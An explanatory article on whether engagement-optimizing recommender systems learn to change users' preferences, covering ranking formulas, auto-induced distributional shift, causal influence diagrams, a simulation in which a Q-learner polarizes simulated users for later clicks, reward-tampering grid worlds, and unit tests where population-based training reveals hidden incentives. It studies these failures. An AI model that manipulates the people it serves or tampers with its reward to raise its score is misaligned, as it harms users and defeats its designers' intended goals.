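# Recommender systems' incentives to change their users' preferences

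## What does it mean for a recommender to gain by changing its users?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a large collection. The items can be posts, videos, songs, products or other people's accounts. Recommender systems produce the Facebook feed, the YouTube home page and the stream of clips on TikTok. Most personalize their output, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things. Companies commonly judge these systems by engagement, meaning recorded responses such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits.

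A system judged that way can improve its figures by finding more of what people already like. Its figures also improve if people come to like things that produce more engagement. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on learning systems, warns that a recommender expected to predict engaging content could instead keep users on a site "by making them into something that can be engaged". In what follows, a preference is what a person is disposed to choose or value at a given time. Platforms and researchers can't observe preferences directly and have to infer them from behaviour, which is one reason changes in preferences are hard to establish.

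### How a recommender works

Platforms keep the details of their systems private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the common design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. In this pipeline, automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A rough procedure that takes little compute then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 candidates that might plausibly interest the user. On a service built around following people, the candidates are mostly new posts from accounts the user follows. On other services, a smaller version of the main ranking model picks the candidates. The main model ranks them, a re-ranking step breaks up runs of similar items, and the user is shown the top of the list, called a "slate".

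Ranking is where engagement comes in. For each candidate, the platform's models estimate how likely this user is to click it, like it, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The social network X (2026) has published the code behind its "For You" feed, and in the release of 15 May 2026 a transformer (the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots) reads the record of what a user liked, replied to and shared, and puts out fifteen probabilities for each post. They cover likes, replies and reposts, and also the chance that the user will mute, block or report. The score is

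score = Σ weight_i × P(action_i)

with positive weights on the welcome responses and negative weights on the hostile ones.

A post's ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A holiday photo with a 0.10 probability of a like, 0.01 of a reply and 0.001 of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A jibe at a politician that is half as likely to get a like, four times as likely to get a reply and twice as likely to get a block scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35, so it ranks above the photo.

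According to Thorburn and colleagues, no real platform ranks on engagement alone; the formulas also include terms such as the probability that an item is low-quality news. Still, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists maximizing predicted engagement among the most common approaches in the industry, citing disclosures by Meta, TikTok and X. It also quotes a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg that shows how loosely engagement tracks what people like. Zuckerberg wrote that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules drew more engagement on average, even when users later told the company they disliked them.

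The platform logs what it shows and what each user does, and engineers train the models that supply the probabilities to predict those records. This creates a feedback loop, because each feed shapes the behaviour used to make the next one. The logs also contain no responses to items that the platform never showed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, models the result. If the system has a low estimate of someone's interest in a category, it rarely shows them that category, so they do little that could correct the estimate, and it stays low. A temporary campaign that pushes the category into the feed can produce responses that correct the estimate, but the feed stays different after the campaign only if those responses go into the system's next update. The user's tastes may have been the same all along, so a lasting change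 in what someone sees is weak evidence of a change in what they want.

### Reward, policy, state and horizon

Researchers usually describe effects that build up over many recommendations in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest score. The reward is the score at one step, which for a recommender is normally some measure of engagement. The policy is the rule that chooses the next slate based on the history so far. The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, and for a recommender an important part of it is the user's mental state.

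Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write this down compactly. At step t the user has preferences u_t, a list of numbers. An item x_t is a list of the same length, and the value of engaging with it is the product u_t · x_t: multiply the lists entry by entry and add. If the entries stand for politics and cookery, a user with preferences (2, 1) gets 2 from a purely political item and 1 from a recipe. The preferences belong to a larger internal state z_t, which also holds whatever else affects the user's later behaviour. The policy produces a slate s_t, the user picks an item from it, and the internal state moves on with probability

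P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t).

The slate appears in that expression. What the system shows today affects who will be choosing tomorrow.

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. A myopic system is trained for the immediate response, and a long-horizon system for the sum of responses over many steps. Instead of a sharp cutoff, engineers often use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a click k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as a click now. Setting γ = 0 makes the system fully myopic. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders have traditionally been myopic but increasingly optimize long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a recent example, reports that Pinterest uses rewards aimed at deeper sessions and retention.

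Neither kind of training rewards or penalizes the preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on the standard metrics, so long as the user stayed engaged.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

Much of machine learning assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, so that tomorrow's users behave like yesterday's. Running a recommender undermines this assumption. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own outputs. A crash-prediction model trained on summer data also faces a shift when the roads turn snowy, but the model didn't cause that shift. The paper's main example of ADS is a recommender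 scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

The shift can take two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of people who use the service changes (a change in P(x)). For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may draw readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. In concept shift, a given user comes to respond to different things (a change in P(y|x)). As an example, Krueger and colleagues cite experiments on the illusory truth effect, in which people who had already seen a fake news story judged it more accurate, and presumably would take more interest in it later.

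A recommender's click rate can rise because some users leave or because users respond differently. Suppose a service has 50 partisans who click 60% of what they see and 50 moderates who click 20%, for an average of 40%. If half the moderates leave, the average rises to about 47%, though nobody's tastes have changed. If all the moderates stay and their rate rises to 30%, the average rises to 45%. The click rate alone doesn't show which of these happened. The recommender's incentive also depends on what the platform rewards. If each user sees one item per round, the departures cut total clicks per round from 40 to 35, so driving those moderates away increases a reward based on click rate but reduces one based on total clicks.

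Even concept shift is broader than a change in preferences. Thorburn and colleagues mention that people press a "like" button more often when a platform makes it bigger, which is a change in their responses but not in their tastes.

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, so the system has changed the data that would be used to check its predictions. On their account, this change serves the designers' goal of reducing collisions, whereas a manipulative news feed changes its readers' interests when its designers wanted better predictions of the interests readers already had. This distinction helps only where the goal is clear. If the stated goal is "long-term engagement", it is unclear whether giving a user a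 new enthusiasm for opera counts as success or as cheating.

### A worked example with ten recommendations

Suppose a recommender shows one user ten items, one at a time, and receives one point of reward per click. Under plan A, it shows items that the user clicks with probability 0.5, and the user's preferences don't change, so the expected total is 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks.

Plan B starts with three items of a kind that the user clicks with probability only 0.3. After these three, the user has acquired a taste for that kind of item and clicks it with probability 0.8 at each of the remaining seven steps. The expected total is 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5 clicks.

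Plan B gets 0.2 fewer clicks than plan A at each of the first three steps, 0.6 fewer in all, and 0.3 more at each step after that. It therefore catches up after two more steps. For any horizon H of at least three steps, B is ahead when 0.9 + 0.8(H − 3) > 0.5H, which simplifies to H > 5.

| Horizon (steps) | Plan A, expected clicks | Plan B, expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
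| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A learner trained only for the next click always picks plan A, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3. Over an endless series of recommendations with discount factor γ, plan B is better when 0.3γ³ > 0.2(1 − γ³), or γ is above roughly 0.74.

Plan B can be better even if the change is not certain. Suppose the change succeeds with probability q, and that if it fails, the recommender detects this and goes back to the items the user clicks with probability 0.5. Plan B then yields an expected 4.4 + 2.1q clicks over ten steps, which is more than plan A yields when q exceeds about 0.29.

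The example depends on two links, which *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) identifies in its analysis of a system that selects content. What the system shows must influence the user's opinions, and the influenced opinions must in turn affect the quantity that the system maximizes. If the three opening items don't change the user's opinions and the recommender keeps showing items of that kind anyway, plan B earns 3.0 clicks, so nobody would pick it.

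A real system might not find plan B, even though the plan does better in the end. Plan B looks worse than A, or no better, for the first five steps, and a platform has little data to learn from if its logs contain few runs of three such items. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does so. In their small simulations, changes to the training procedure could reveal an incentive that had been hidden from the learner.

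The arithmetic also doesn't show what happened to the user. The 0.8 could come from a new love of chess, from a compulsion, or from information alone, since the user may never have heard of the channel and would have clicked on it all along if they had known about it.

### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known claim that something like plan B is already happening. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considered social media algorithms designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He wrote that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they like to click on. He argued that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to increase its own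 reward. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Russell has since put the claim slightly differently. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that the way to maximize clicks is to send people a chain of content that makes them more susceptible to clicking on whatever comes later. Susceptibility differs from predictability, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. Predictability helps a system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts, and it helps a click-maximizer when it makes it easier to find items the user will click. Susceptibility raises clicks directly, as in plan B. Russell qualified the claim in the same interview, saying that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that the data needed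 to check this were inaccessible inside the companies.

The claim is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

- Feeds change people. Someone who uses the feed ends up with preferences that they would not otherwise have had. To show this one needs a comparison, ideally an experiment, since people's tastes drift anyway.
- The change raises engagement. A feed might well change people in ways that cost the platform clicks, for instance by boring them with a subject they used to enjoy.
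- The system came to act this way because the change raises engagement. This is a claim about training, and one would have to show that the system would have behaved otherwise had the change not paid.

Even strong evidence that feeds change people doesn't settle the claim about training. A myopic ranker that shows popular, angry posts because people click on them today might leave its users angrier and more engaged next year, even though next year's clicks played no part in its training. Russell makes all three claims together when he describes a rational entity that modifies its environment to maximize reward.

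Freitas-Groff, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, doubts the claim about training. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but is surprised by the claim that current ones do. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it should be too small to detect against the noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they would already click on. He also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling them about something new, such as a YouTube channel that leads to many more videos.

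Recommenders may gain by changing their users' preferences because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues note that this is because more content is available for them, or because a strong taste brings more engagement than a lukewarm one. But in the same 2022 paper, which Russell co-authored, they also acknowledged that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Later experiments with real users mainly test whether feeds change people.

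### Statistical error and adversarial optimization

The claim about training reflects a wider disagreement over whether this kind of failure is a statistical error or adversarial optimization. A statistical error is a harmful output that comes from imperfect data or faulty generalization, rather than from training selecting it because it raises the model's score. Krueger and colleagues describe a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthma patients, because those in the data had received more aggressive care. A hospital that relied on the model to treat such patients less aggressively would have put them in danger, but the model's score did not depend on harming anyone. Adversarial optimization is a search that finds and exploits weaknesses in a person, a measure or a safeguard because doing so raises its score. It requires no malice or understanding of the person,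 only a process that tries variations and keeps those that score well. Plan B would be an example if training arrived at it because of the later clicks. Better data and a more capable model should reduce statistical errors, but they can make a search for weaknesses more effective. A feed full of quarrels could result from either or both, as when a platform mistakes angry replies for enjoyment and its ranking then favours whatever produces more of them.

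## What does a recommender that plans ahead learn to do?

A recommender that plans ahead could learn something like plan B, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show that it would. Researchers have studied this question with causal diagrams, which trace the ways a recommendation can affect the reward, and with simulated users whose tastes change in response to what they see.

### Causal influence diagrams

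A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses square decision nodes for the system's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities it maximizes, and round chance nodes for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it chooses.

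*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) diagrams a recommender whose decision is which posts to show and whose utility is the user's clicks. The diagram shows the user's opinions both before and after the posts influence them. Arrows run from the posts to the influenced opinions, and from the influenced opinions to the clicks. No arrow runs from the posts to the original opinions, because the recommender can't change the past.

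The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. This means that the system's choices may affect its reward by changing the variable. Such a path runs through the influenced opinions but not the original ones. An older measure, the "intervention incentive", would also count the original opinions, because a recommender would get more clicks if it could somehow set them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* criticizes that measure for including events that the system has no way to bring about.

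The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let U be the clicks, X the influenced opinions and d some alternative choice of posts. Then U_{X_d} is the number of clicks the user would give to the posts actually shown if they held the opinions that d would have produced. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_{π*}[U | pa],

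where pa is the information available at the decision. In the ten-item example, with plan A as the alternative d, the two sides are 3.0 and 6.5 clicks, and the difference comes entirely through the change in taste.

Those figures come from click probabilities, which a diagram doesn't contain. An arrow shows that one variable can depend on another, but the real dependence may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn, in their paper on reward tampering, that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish one. They use "instrumental goal" to mean an event that the system can cause and that would increase its reward. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the graphical test also can't compare the strengths of different incentives.

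### The path through the user's hidden preferences

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) drew such a diagram for recommenders described in the recent technical literature. The state in these systems is mostly a record of behaviour, such as a user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. In the simplest diagram, the current record S_x and the recommendation A_x determine the next record S_{x+1}, and the reward R_x depends on how the two records differ.

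They argue that this diagram leaves something out. Suppose that Alice and Bob, two students, have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The two records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So the diagram needs another node, θ^T_x, for the interests that the user's record doesn't reveal. (The T refers to the transition from one state to the next, which these interests help to determine.) What people read can change their interests, so an arrow runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests. That creates the path

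A_x → θ^T_{x+1} → S_{x+2} → R_{x+1}.

Today's recommendation changes the user's hidden interests, which affect whether the user clicks on the next item. That click enters the record and earns a reward. The designers want the system to earn the same reward by a different path, A_x → S_{x+1} → R_x, in which the user clicks on an item because it already suits them.

### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement. Under one of their two definitions, tampering is learnable for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the variables θ^T_t. This requires both the path in the diagram and some achievable change in the user's interests that would increase the expected reward.

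The second definition concerns what the system has learned. Let π be its policy, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if and only if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one state.

The comparison with π′ is needed because a planner may sacrifice immediate clicks for reasons other than changing users' preferences. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose tastes are fixed and who leave after the first item they dislike. The first type likes items in category 1 with probability 0.95, and the second type with probability 0.10. For category 2, the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81. A myopic recommender always shows category 2, which has the higher average,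 and gets 4.01 likes per user. The best policy always shows category 1 and gets 9.55, because it keeps the first type for a long time, though it quickly loses most of the second. Some users may object to that policy, but it doesn't exploit user tampering, since π and π′ are the same.

The definition also covers influence that users welcome. A recommender that spaced out its cookery videos so that the user didn't tire of cookery would count as exploiting tampering, because it would be acting on its influence over the user's preferences.

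Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that learnable tampering is "practically uniformly present" among leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning. The diagram doesn't support a claim that strong. It shows that the path exists in designs of this kind, but their first definition also requires that changing the user increases the recommender's reward, which has to be measured.

### Tampering with transitions or with the reward function

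Russell claims that some social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggested that such algorithms, if they exist, would already be tampering with their reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with this classification, which matters because it affects which remedies could work.

In reward-function tampering, the system changes the rule that turns outcomes into reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a learner pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the learner can step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner that finds the policy that earns the most reward sets both rewards to +1 and then pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

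A recommender that gets one point per click can change its users without changing how it is rewarded. The user is part of its environment, so changing the user changes the probability that a given recommendation leads to a click. In reinforcement learning, this probability belongs to the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class user tampering as "transition tampering".

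One family of remedies for reward tampering has the system score the future it plans using its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. In the grid world, this removes the incentive to use the tiles. Applied literally to a recommender, it does not discourage plan B, because plan B never changes the reward function.

Other remedies have the system learn its goal from a source that it can't influence. A direct-learning agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended goal. A counterfactual agent pursues the goal that the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, neither remedy carries over to user tampering, nor does the version of current-reward scoring in which the system takes account of how its own goal will change. All three assume that the hidden parameters are "uninformative",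 which means that they don't directly affect the next state. In a recommender they do, because people's interests affect their clicks and the state records those clicks. If the designers left clicks out of the state, reinforcement learning couldn't connect the system's recommendations with their results. The remedies also assume that the intended goal stays the same whatever the system does, but a recommender influences the preferences it is supposed to serve.

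A version of current-reward scoring that ignores future changes to the goal doesn't need the "uninformative" assumption. The designers would fit a model of the user's preferences, then reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts rather than the user's actual clicks. Everitt and colleagues proposed this redesign in *Agent Incentives*. It removes the path through influenced opinions, provided that the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in theory, but point out that the model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would still see little about it. To update the model safely, the designers would have to distinguish such changes from ones the recommender caused, which they don't yet know how to do.

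### The simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulated news service to find out whether a learner would use the path. The service makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Every click is worth one point, and the discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start. Each of the five users has a starting probability of clicking on an item from each source.

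| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These probabilities change only when a left-wing or right-wing user is shown an item from the opposing side. The user's probability of clicking on items from their own side is then multiplied by a random "polarization factor" that averages more than 1. The centrist's probabilities never change. The experiment caps the probabilities at 0.75, although the formal definition in the paper's appendix caps them at 1.

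The recommender learns by Q-learning. This method keeps a running estimate, for each state and each possible action, of the total reward that will follow. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An action that earns nothing now can therefore acquire a high estimate if it tends to lead to states where clicks come easily. The state consists of six counts, namely how many items from each source the user has seen and how many of those they have clicked on. The programme picks one of the five users at random for each training episode and doesn't tell the recommender which.

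Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained policy for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With the left-wing users it went through a clear sequence:

- For roughly the first quarter of the episode it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing items, and the responses helped to identify the user.
- In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked on but which strengthened their taste for left-wing ones.
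- In the second half it recommended mostly left-wing items and collected the extra clicks.

The recommender did the reverse with the right-wing users and followed the centrist's initial preferences. The same sequence appeared with four users who were not in its training data, including one whose initial preferences were 0.5 for left-wing items and 0.05 for the others.

The paper doesn't state how large the polarization factor was, but a rough calculation shows that it needn't have been large for the sequence to increase total clicks. Suppose a strong-left user sees 7 items for profiling, then 8 right-wing items and 15 left-wing ones. Each right-wing item gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one would, so the recommender loses 2.4 clicks in all. It makes up this loss over the last 15 items if the user's probability of clicking on them rises by 0.16, from 0.40 to 0.56. Eight right-wing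 items are enough for this if each raises the probability by a little over 4% of its current value. If the probability reaches the cap of 0.75, the recommender ends up 2.85 clicks ahead.

### Did the learner exploit tampering?

The paper's second definition suggests a direct test, setting the polarization factor to exactly 1, retraining, and comparing the two policies. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report doing this, and instead infer exploitation from the sequence of recommendations. The inference is still a good one, because if tastes were fixed, showing a strong-left user a long run of right-wing items would lose clicks, and a few would be enough to check what kind of user it was. The centrist is also a partial control. The recommender can't influence this user and doesn't go through the sequence, but the control is only partial because the centrist's starting tastes also differ from the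 others'.

The reward curves are harder to interpret. The paper plots the learned policy's cumulative reward against that of two simpler recommenders. One always chooses sources at random. The other, modelled loosely on a multi-armed bandit learner, chooses at random for the first ten items and then always picks the source with the highest average reward so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that the second recommender earned rewards similar to those of the learned policy. They find this worrying because retraining the system several times kept producing the tampering policy, even though other policies earned about as much reward.

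But the baseline also tampers with its users' preferences. Its ten random choices show a left-wing user more than three right-wing items on average. If each of these multiplied the user's taste for left-wing items by 1.1, three would raise a probability of 0.40 to about 0.53. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such policies may polarize users a little by chance. This change raises the baseline's score, as it does the learned policy's, so their similar scores don't show that a recommender that didn't change its users' preferences would do as well. The random recommender has the same flaw, since a third of what it shows a partisan comes from the opposing side.

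The learned sequence may not be the best available, which could be another reason why it did no better than the baseline. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose Q-learning with a plain table of estimates over the deep version common in industry because the plain version provably converges on the best policy. But the proof applies when the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Here the user's interests are hidden, as in the example of Alice and Bob, so two users with the same six counts can respond differently.

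### How much depends on the simulated users

The simulation shows that a standard algorithm, rewarded only for clicks, can learn to polarize users without being told that polarization is possible. But the researchers assumed that opposing views polarize people and that polarized people click more, so the experiment can't show that either is true of real users. For the first assumption, they cite studies led by the sociologist Christopher Bail, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They call their model greatly simplified and say that it reveals less about how tampering would appear in practice.

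A different assumption about people changes what a planner should do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 users over 30 steps, with 200 repetitions. The users click on what they already agree with, and that content drives their opinions to extremes. The recommender follows a fixed rule instead of learning one. More varied recommendations reduce engagement in this simulation, so a system trained only for the next click would also polarize its users, and polarization wouldn't show that a system had planned ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans's assumption gives a more informative experiment, because the recommender has to lose clicks before it can gain any, as in plan B.

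Planning can also favour variety. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses KuaiSim, a simulator built on short-video data, in which users get bored and end their sessions early if they see too much similar content. A long-horizon recommender therefore gains by varying what it shows. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users, by contrast, always stay for all 30 items, however many unwelcome ones they see, so the recommender loses a few clicks during the polarizing phase but no users.

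Their users don't resist either. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) mathematically analyzes people who adapt their clicking to limit how far the recommender moves their opinions. Under one such strategy, users click less and less and eventually stop, so their opinions drift less in the long run than those of passive users. Users who care enough about keeping their original opinions are better off this way, even though they miss content they would have enjoyed. A recommender facing such users would collect fewer clicks in the second half of its plan.

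Some follow-up work gives the learner the goal of influencing people. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by an earlier version of the user tampering paper, trains agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr writes that the thesis isn't meant to prove that tampering is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) likewise uses deep reinforcement learning to find the inputs that best steer a simulated population's opinions through a recommender. Such work bears on what someone could do with a recommender on purpose, but not on whether a reward for clicks would by itself lead a recommender to influence people.

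Kasirzadeh and Evans asked for further tests with more sources, longer episodes, deep Q-learning and more realistic users. Later simulations have made users more realistic in some ways, but haven't repeated the experiment. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), users can like, dislike or ignore an item. Their opinions affect how long they watch it, and how long they watch determines how far their opinions move. The recommender chooses items by past engagement, watch time and popularity, and isn't trained to plan. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses language models to simulate people in networks of 100. Over 200 steps, four kinds of recommendation raised its measure of polarization by 0.05 to 0.12 compared with a network in which people interacted only with their neighbours.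 However, the recommendations also gave people more to read at each step, and the differences shrank when the researchers matched the number of exposures. The user tampering simulation doesn't have this problem, because every user sees 30 items whatever the policy.

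## Can a system trained only for the next click still exploit its effect on users?

Training a recommender only for the next click may not stop it from exploiting its influence on users. Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded their simulated recommender for clicks up to 30 steps ahead. Plan B, which gives up clicks at first to get more later, would not earn more reward for a recommender trained only for the next click. But Krueger and colleagues found, on very small problems, that a learner trained only for immediate reward can still learn to give up reward now for more later if another procedure selects among learners, and occasionally even without such a procedure.

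### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed, meaning that the learner wouldn't show the incentivised behaviour more often than chance even with unlimited capacity and training. Even when an incentive is revealed, a learner might not pursue it.

If some types of user are harder to predict than others, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive them away. This incentive exists whatever algorithm the engineers choose, but it stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with its effect on who comes back. A procedure that compares several recommenders after their audiences have changed can reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to predict who will leave, or because changing the interests of those who stay improves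 its score more.

An incentive still exists when it is hidden from a system. Krueger and colleagues compare this with supervised learning, where a model would score better if it overfitted to the test data, and engineers prevent this only as long as they keep that data out of training. A recommender can also still change people's tastes as a by-product, even when the incentive to do so is hidden. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping preferences as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments.

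A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because its training hides that incentive or because the learner is too weak or undertrained, and it is hard to tell which from its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", problems simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### The two unit tests

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any input. Both average zero, so the best prediction at any single step is (0, 0). The variance of y₂ is always 1, while y₁ has variance σ² in one state of the environment and is always zero in the other. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next step will be in the state where y₁ is zero.

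That prediction increases the current error but reduces the next one. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts (0, 0) has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its error on y₂ but has no error on y₁, for a total of about 1.25. This strategy lowers the average error over time whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a larger current error to reduce the next one.

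The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe. The reward is

R = I(previous action = cooperate) − ½ I(current action = cooperate) − ½,

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
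| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns it 1/2 more now but 1 less at the next step. An agent that cooperates with probability p at every step averages (p − 1)/2, so always defecting averages −1/2 and always cooperating averages 0.

Cooperating counts as failure here, even though it sounds like the good outcome. Like the opening items of plan B, it lowers the reward now and puts the environment in a state where later rewards are higher. The designers intended the agent to optimize only its present reward, so they want it to defect.

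The baseline learners behaved as intended and almost never acted on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues trained the predictor by gradient descent, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the error on the current example. They trained the agent with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely if a high reward follows it, and set the discount factor γ to 0.

### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), a method that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It puts an outer loop of selection around the ordinary training:

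1. Many learners train in parallel for a number of steps T, called the interval.
2. The outer loop scores each learner. In the unit tests, it used only the loss or reward at the last step of the interval.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including the parameters that determine their behaviour.
4. It randomly alters the settings of all the learners, leaving those parameters alone, and training resumes.

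Copying the parameters lets the outer loop select directly for a behaviour, whereas tuning only the learning rate would influence behaviour indirectly.

With PBT, many learners failed both tests, although their own training was as myopic as before and the performance measure was the same. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and failures were more common in the larger ones. A larger population is more likely to contain a few learners that cooperate unusually often, which PBT then keeps and copies. Shorter intervals also increased failures, because they give the outer loop more chances to select.

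PBT revealed the incentive even with T = 1, when it selected after every step on the reward from that step alone. This may seem surprising, because longer intervals let the outer loop compare learners over a longer period. The average (p − 1)/2 helps to explain the result, because it applies to any single step, provided that the same learner also took the previous action. One step's rewards therefore reflect each learner's past behaviour and tend to favour learners that cooperate often, even though nobody adds up rewards over time.

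Krueger and colleagues describe a case with five agents and no inner training. All five cooperate and earn 0, until agent 1 switches to defecting and earns 1/2. Population-based training (PBT) then replaces agent 2 with a copy of agent 1. At the next step, agent 2 defects after a cooperation in its environment and earns 1/2, while agent 1 defects after a defection and earns −1/2. PBT then replaces agent 1 with a copy of agent 2. Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle repeats from there, but their reward table implies that both defectors now earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, so PBT replaces the defectors with cooperators over the next few steps.

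The same table suggests that cooperation is easier to sustain than to start. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 at its first step, and PBT with an interval of one overwrites it immediately. In the experiments, however, the agents began with random policies, so some already cooperated often.

### Longer time scales and correlation

Krueger and colleagues proposed that population-based training (PBT) reveals the incentive in two ways. It can select for results over a longer period than the inner training does, and it can exploit the correlation between a learner's current policy and the state that policy has already produced. They ran two control experiments to separate these effects.

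One experiment replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which works on the longer time scale, and rewarded it for the sum of the last T rewards. Agents learned to cooperate when T was greater than 1, but not otherwise. An outer loop that adds up rewards can therefore undo the inner loop's myopia, even without PBT's copying.

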